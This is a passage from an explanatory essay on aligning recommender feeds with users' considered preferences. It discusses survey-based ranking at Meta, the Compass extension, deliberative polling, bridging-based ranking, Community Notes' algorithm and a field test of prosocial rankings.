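Commercial incentives can influence even a survey, as Meta's choice of question shows. If a company tries several questions and keeps the one that best predicts whether users return, it will tend to discard questions whose answers conflict with that behavior, and these are the ones that could reveal a habit users regret. The live test has the same limitation because it counts additional sessions as a success, and compulsive checking also produces them. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a next-day prediction and a 14-day test do not establish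 longer-term value to users.

How much this matters depends on how often satisfying users conflicts with retaining them. Milli and colleagues point out that companies that sell advertising want people to stay longer, and may be reluctant to use stated preferences if doing so reduces time spent or retention. They also give some reasons for optimism. Staff from several platforms have reported that ranking with survey answers can improve retention, and in an experiment that moved politically hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds, users liked and shared posts as much as before.

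*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* found a more direct commercial benefit. It compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose recommendations based on what they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more. But when recommendations were based on what they ideally wanted, people felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

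Subscriptions might bring the company's interests closer to the user's. In the discussion below Vendrov and Nixon's essay, a commenter who works on Netflix's recommender argued that the company has a financial incentive to keep subscribers rather than to maximise viewing, and so should serve people well if they pay for what they want. The commenter also asked what it would mean if recommendations based on stated preferences led more people to cancel. They might have found the programmes dull, or decided they had better things to do. Retention data would look the same in both cases, so a subscription service still needs to ask people why they cancelled.

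### Prompting reflection while people scroll

Reflection takes effort, and people seldom do it unprompted while scrolling through short videos. Compass, a browser extension by Barua and colleagues, prompts them as they scroll through YouTube Shorts. A user might ask to see more scientific fun facts and to avoid video games. Compass compares upcoming videos with these preferences and asks about doubtful cases, such as whether a clip about human culture counts as a fun fact. If a user watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, Compass suggests avoiding them.

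Compass also acts on the answers without YouTube's cooperation. It removes videos that match an "avoid" preference before they appear. When fewer than 6% of recent videos match something the user wants more of, it searches for such videos and simulates watching and liking them in a background tab, so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more of them. If that takes too long, it inserts matching videos directly into the feed.

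Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used the full system. The other seven could also write preferences, but they got no prompts and had to press a button whenever they wanted the feed realigned. In the Compass group, 49.3% of the videos people watched matched something they had asked to see more of, compared with 20.3% in the other group. Compass users refined their preferences an average of 11.50 times each, while the comparison group made only one refinement in total, and one person in that group forgot that the system existed.

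The prompts clearly got people to respond more often, but it is less clear whether people reflected. Of the 92 refinements in the Compass group, 76 only marked a video as a good or bad example of a preference, which takes a moment. Only ten changed the wording of a preference. People mostly asked for subjects, such as football or a particular sitcom, and rarely addressed how varied their feed was or whether they were watching compulsively. The Compass group rated their browsing as more purposeful and their time as better spent than the comparison group did, but neither difference was statistically significant. They reported significantly more control over their feeds.

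The 49.3% figure also needs some care because a classifier, not the participants, decided whether each video matched a written preference. In a separate test against participants' own labels, the same method made a fair number of mistakes, scoring 0.675 out of 1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and false matches. Compass also inserts matching videos and simulates engagement with them, which would probably raise the percentage even if nobody reflected. A comparison group with these automatic changes but without the prompts would have separated the two effects.

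The results are at best suggestive because the study had only 15 participants, mostly aged 18 to 24 and recruited through personal connections. They also used a desktop browser, although most people watch short videos on their phones. Still, the difference between 92 refinements and one is large enough to suggest that a settings page alone will collect very few considered preferences.

### Predicting careful judgments

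Careful judgments take a lot of effort to collect, so a platform would have far fewer of them than Meta had survey answers. It would still need a proxy model to predict everyone else's judgments, and that model would have to extrapolate much further from its training data.

Another commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's essay described how this could go wrong. A company collects as many deliberative judgments as it can afford, perhaps a few thousand, and trains a model on them. The model then gives a high score to harmful material unlike anything the reviewers considered. The commenter's example was posts that encourage suicide, which the model might score highly because it had learned that encouraging people to do what they want is good.

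For example, suppose that people looking back on their month were glad they had watched long, earnest videos about health and regretted short, silly ones. A model could learn from their answers that long, earnest videos are valuable. It would then give a high score to an hour-long lecture urging diabetics to stop taking insulin, if no reviewer had seen anything like it.

Ranking makes such mistakes more serious because it selects the items with the highest scores. If 1,000 of a million candidate videos are harmful in some unfamiliar way, a model that correctly rejects 99% of those 1,000 still gives high scores to ten. Those ten may end up near the top of many people's feeds, even though the model's average accuracy would look excellent.

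Some features of existing systems limit the damage. Meta's model only adjusts an existing score, and it makes no adjustment when its prediction is uncertain. Compass asks users about the videos for which its predictions are uncertain. But both safeguards depend on accurate estimates of uncertainty, and a model can assign very high confidence to its prediction for an item that is nothing like its training data. It would help to have people regularly review the items that the model scores highest, including those with high-confidence predictions, and to retrain the model on their answers.

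People willing to spend an hour reviewing their month may value mindless fun less than other users do, so a model trained on their judgments could remove it from the feeds of people who value it. Weighting reviewers by age and activity would not fix this, because they would still differ from other users in their attitude to fun. The commenter also suggested that reviewers might judge their own pleasures too harshly, which would make the feed so serious that people stopped using it.

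Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a self-described rough research note, proposes a recommender that would still be engaging in the moment but would select items people were glad to have seen weeks later. It would ask users after a few days which items had been worthwhile, and occasionally interview them in more depth. These few careful answers would anchor a model that otherwise relied on more plentiful data. Combining sources is meant to keep the system from exploiting the flaws of any one of them. Forethought expects the data to be hard to get, partly because people may not remember or understand which items benefited them. A good system might also need many long-term judgments, which people would provide only if the system were already good.

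Delayed judgments would not be enough to catch the insulin lecture either. Viewers who regretted watching it would say so days later at the earliest, and those who believed it might call it the most worthwhile video of the week. The platform would still need user reports and medical reviewers to find it sooner.

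## Judgments reached by groups: deliberative polling and bridging

Suppose Lena reads her friend's article about the missing replies, thinks it over, and decides that she enjoys the argument clips anyway. That is an informed, deliberative judgment, and a recommender that followed it would send her more clips. The calmer speakers would still look as if they had no answer, and the channel would still have reason to cut their replies. Lena can decide whether the clips are worth her time, but her decision also affects people who had no part in it.

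A ranking formula has even wider effects. If a platform counts a reply as ten times a like, people who post for a living learn to provoke replies, and everyone sees their posts. Feeds that satisfy each user separately can together produce a result few would choose for a whole society, as with the one-sided political feeds that Milli and colleagues got when they ranked tweets by stated preference. Few people will review their feeds carefully unless something prompts them, as the Compass trial suggested.

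A platform could instead ask a small group to think carefully on behalf of everyone, an option the Knight-Georgetown Institute allows for. Or it could leave people's judgments as they are and combine them differently, favouring posts that appeal to people who usually disagree.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling in the late 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had a good opportunity to consider it. Fishkin now directs Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs such polls with partners around the world. A poll has five steps:

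1. The organisers recruit a representative sample of the population, and its members answer a survey.
2. Participants receive a briefing that sets out the proposals, with arguments for and against each. Outside advisers check it for balance.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups. A moderator, or moderating software, shares out speaking time, encourages quiet members and steps in when someone is rude.
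4. Each group agrees on questions, which experts with competing views answer in front of all the groups. Discussions and expert sessions alternate.
5. Participants answer the survey again, individually.

Ideally, a control group answers both surveys without deliberating, so the organisers can tell whether opinion would have changed anyway. Participants do not have to reach agreement, and they can remain as divided as they were at the start. The result is a set of before-and-after percentages.

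*Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) summarises decades of deliberative polls. People's considered opinions differ systematically from their initial ones, and they change most where people knew least at the start. The main drawback is cost, since a conventional poll brings together a few hundred people at about the same price per head as a small conference.

### Meta's forum on virtual reality

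Meta has used the method in what it calls Community Forums. The largest was held online in December 2022, with more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries, speaking 23 languages, and a control group of similar size. The participants considered 56 proposals about bullying and harassment in virtual reality. The main question was how far a company like Meta should police members-only spaces, which people have chosen to join and where they may expect privacy.

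Stanford's results for members-only spaces include these levels of support. All but the first proposal concern spaces with repeated bullying or harassment.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Give platform owners access to video from members-only spaces | 59% | 71% |
| Warn users as they enter | 76% | 85% |
| Make creators take a course in moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Make the spaces less visible | 53% | 63% |
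| Stop creators making money from them | 49% | 54% |
| Stop creators inviting more people | 43% | 49% |
| Ban creators from making more members-only spaces | 38% | 45% |
| Remove the spaces | 39% | 43% |

Participants' scores on the nine factual questions also rose by about ten percentage points after deliberation. But support crossed 50% only for the proposal about money. On most of the proposals, deliberation enlarged an existing majority or left a minority still short of half.

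The forum was not about ranking a feed, though its proposal to make some spaces less visible comes closest, since it concerns what users are likely to come across. Meta reports one product change, saying that the forum "played a direct role" in the addition of mute assist, a tool that can automatically mute other people's expletives at a level each user chooses. The tool works in public worlds, although the forum's main question was about members-only ones, and it does not affect ranking. Meta's other forums have dealt with generative AI, AI agents and climate misinformation. The climate forum, a 2022 pilot with 257 people, came nearer to recommendations because it considered problematic climate content on Facebook.

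### From a group's conclusions to everyone's feed

Applying the method to a recommender would also require turning percentages into a ranking rule, which would sometimes be easy. In the invented example where a clip of two people arguing outranked a cooking video, a reply counted ten times as much as a like. Suppose a panel of users studies how such weights work and concludes that a reply should count no more than a like. With a reply weight of 1, the argument scores 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.01 and the cooking video scores 0.20 + 0.005 = 0.205. The cooking video would then outrank the argument for everyone, and nobody would have to predict what millions of other users would conclude about each post.

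Most conclusions would be harder to apply. If the panel says that feeds should contain less hostility, company staff still have to define hostility, train a classifier to detect it and decide how far to demote the posts it finds. Their choices could change the feed a great deal or hardly at all. They could reduce their own discretion by building several versions of the feed and bringing the panel back to compare them.

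Interpreting a poll also requires deciding how much support is enough. Stanford's summary lists stopping creators from making money among the severe punishments that participants "declined to endorse", although 54% supported it. That may be a reasonable reading of a narrow majority, but a company that turned polls into rules would need to set its threshold before seeing the results.

### Who sets the terms, and who has to accept the result

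The people who write the briefing have considerable influence, especially because the participants who know least change their opinions most. More than 80% of the participants in Meta's forum thought the issue guide was balanced, which suggests that its tone was fair, but people new to a subject can hardly notice when an argument is missing. Lena was content with half an hour of argument clips a week for the same reason. Sessions with competing experts help because an expert can raise what the briefing left out. Organisers could also commission two briefings from rival authors, give each to half of the sample and compare the results.

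When members of the public submit the arguments, there may be too many for anyone to read, and whoever selects them gains the influence that the briefing's authors had. Syed and colleagues propose a published selection rule that uses only endorsements and links between arguments, so anyone can rerun it to check why a participant saw a particular argument. In their simulations, the rule's coverage of the available reasons was within 0.035 of the maximum possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random selection did about as well when every submission gave proper reasons, but worse when a realistic share did not. Publishing the rule did not prevent manipulation. When a coordinated group flooded the system with similar arguments, coverage fell from 0.81 to 0.34, or to 0.44 with a defence that gave less weight to arguments from the same group.

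The agenda is a more serious problem when a company pays for the poll. Meta looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad. Whether a feed should try to maximise the time people spend on it meets all three criteria, but Meta decides whether to ask that question and what to do with the answer. *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), published by Meta, describes its forum as part of an effort to give more people a voice in developing its apps. Meta now says that the results inform its product and policy decisions, but this wording is loose enough to let it disregard them. A regulator or an independent body could set the questions instead, and a company could commit in advance to adopting certain results or explaining publicly why it had not.

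Even a well-run poll includes very few of the users its result would affect. Under one standard of democratic legitimacy, which *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) takes from Dryzek and List, the people a decision affects should be able to deliberate in making it. Users outside the sample had no such chance, and may still hold an opinion that participants gave up after the briefing. Defenders of polls usually reply that the participants resemble the other users and had more time and information, but this shows only what those users might have thought, and people do not normally have to obey a decision just because they might have agreed with it.

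At present, a few employees choose the weights and users have no say, so a representative panel is an improvement, even if it falls short of consent. A platform can also make the panel's choice a default that users can change. This works well for rules meant to serve the person reading the feed, such as how much sport to include, but badly for rules that protect other people. If a panel decides to demote harassment, the users who enjoy harassment are the most likely to switch the rule off, which leaves their targets unprotected. Such rules have to apply to everyone, so they need a stronger justification and some way for users to challenge them.

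### Ranking by agreement across a divide

Bridging-based ranking changes how a platform combines judgments and does not require anyone to deliberate. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define the goal of bridging as greater mutual understanding and trust across divides, which makes room for "productive conflict, deliberation, or cooperation". A recommender counts as bridging to the extent that its choices have this effect. Ovadya and Thorburn want to counter the advantage that divisive posts have when platforms reward attention, not to make people agree.

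Since a platform cannot observe trust directly, it needs a signal to rank by. A simple one is approval from groups that usually disagree. Take an invented service with 70 users in group X and 30 in group Y:

| | Approvals in X | Approvals in Y | Total | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 70 (100%) | 10 (33%) | 80 | 33% |
| Post B | 42 (60%) | 23 (77%) | 65 | 60% |

Ranking by total approval puts A first, by 80 to 65. Ranking by the lower of the two group rates puts B first, by 60% to 33%. The top post under the second rule has fifteen fewer approvals, but most people in both groups like it. The second rule also gives each person in the smaller group more influence, because one more approval in Y raises that group's rate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in X. This would be a strange way to run an election, but it makes sense for finding posts that do not set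 the groups against each other.

The rule also disadvantages minorities. A post C about a problem that mainly affects group Y might be approved by 25 people in Y and 10 in X. The lower of its approval rates in the two groups is 14%, so it ranks below both of the other posts even though most of Y wants it. Hafid and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can erase minority voices in this way. They consider a safeguard from voting theory called justified representation. If a system selects four posts for 100 users, any group of 25 or more users who approve the same post must include at least one person who approves something in the selection. This guarantee is weak, since post B alone would satisfy it for C's 25 supporters in Y, at least 18 of whom must also approve of B. Stricter versions spread representation more evenly over the selected items, but when Hafid and colleagues compared several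 methods on data from a real deliberation platform, none was best on every democratic criterion.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

The example assumes that the platform knows who belongs to which group. Community Notes, the system that adds context to misleading posts on X, works this out from ratings. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's, and X shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful. The code is public. A rating is 0 for not helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 1 for helpful, and the core of the algorithm models the rating that user u gives to note n as

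predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is a baseline shared by all ratings.
- i_u is higher for users who rate generously.
- f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a spectrum of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the approval the note receives beyond what the other terms explain, and it determines whether the note counts as helpful.

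The algorithm chooses values that fit the known ratings closely while keeping the terms small. It penalises large values of i_n more than large values of f_u and f_n, so it attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where possible, and i_n rises only with support that a shared viewpoint cannot explain.

Suppose μ is 0.3, i_u is 0 for everyone, and raters are at either 0.8 or −0.8 on the spectrum. A partisan note with i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0.5 gets a predicted rating of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8 from its own side and 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0 from the other side. A second note with i_n = 0.4 and f_n = 0 gets 0.7 from both sides. If nine in ten raters are on the partisan note's side, that note has the higher average predicted rating, 0.72 against 0.70. The second note ranks higher by i_n, with 0.4 against 0.1.

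The spectrum is whatever division best explains the ratings, which may correspond to left and right but isn't defined in advance. Meta's version of Community Notes similarly looks for agreement among people who have rated differently in the past.

None of these calculations depends on how much thought went into the ratings. A kitten video might score well because people in both groups approved it at a glance. The same people might remain evenly split on abortion after a weekend of briefings and discussion, and a post expressing one side's considered view would score poorly. Bridging can therefore favor posts that people agree on without much thought over posts that express carefully considered but contested views. A platform could combine the methods by collecting considered judgments and then looking for those that both sides share, but it would still have to decide what to do with the judgments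 they don't share.

### A field test on three platforms

Jonathan Stray, who led the 2020 proposal for informed, deliberative judgment, later worked with Baker and other colleagues to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US presidential election (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). The researchers used a browser extension to change desktop users' feeds for several months. Some of the 9,386 participants kept their ordinary feeds as a control group.

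The main outcome was affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. A separate index covered recent experiences on the platforms. Effects are in standard deviations, and asterisks mark statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarization | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
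| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political or social issues with ones meant to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* |
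| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Polarization fell slightly overall. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties averaged about 40 points, and the new rankings reduced it by 1.5, although this result was significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues compare the change to about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization. They found no significant effect on empathy for the other party or support for political violence. The effect might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, including on phones, because creators would have a reason to change what they post, but the experiment could not measure this.

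Diverse Approval was the closest of the five rankings to bridging-based ranking. Its effect on polarization was not distinguishable from zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a reduction as large as the one from Add News. The ranking also tested bridging only indirectly, because a language model predicted how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Republican and the average Democrat would find each post, without ratings from actual members of either party. The researchers did not systematically check these predictions. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, from an average of about three minutes, whereas the five rankings together increased it by 0.3 minutes. Bridging may therefore reduce engagement somewhat even where other changes do not.

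The experience index is the study's closest evidence of what users endorse. It asked whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen something they considered bad for the world. These retrospective judgments became slightly worse, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. But participants did not know which ranking they had, a sensible precaution when measuring polarization, so they could not give an informed opinion of it. Someone whose dislike of the other party had faded a little might have welcomed the change or objected to an algorithm causing it.
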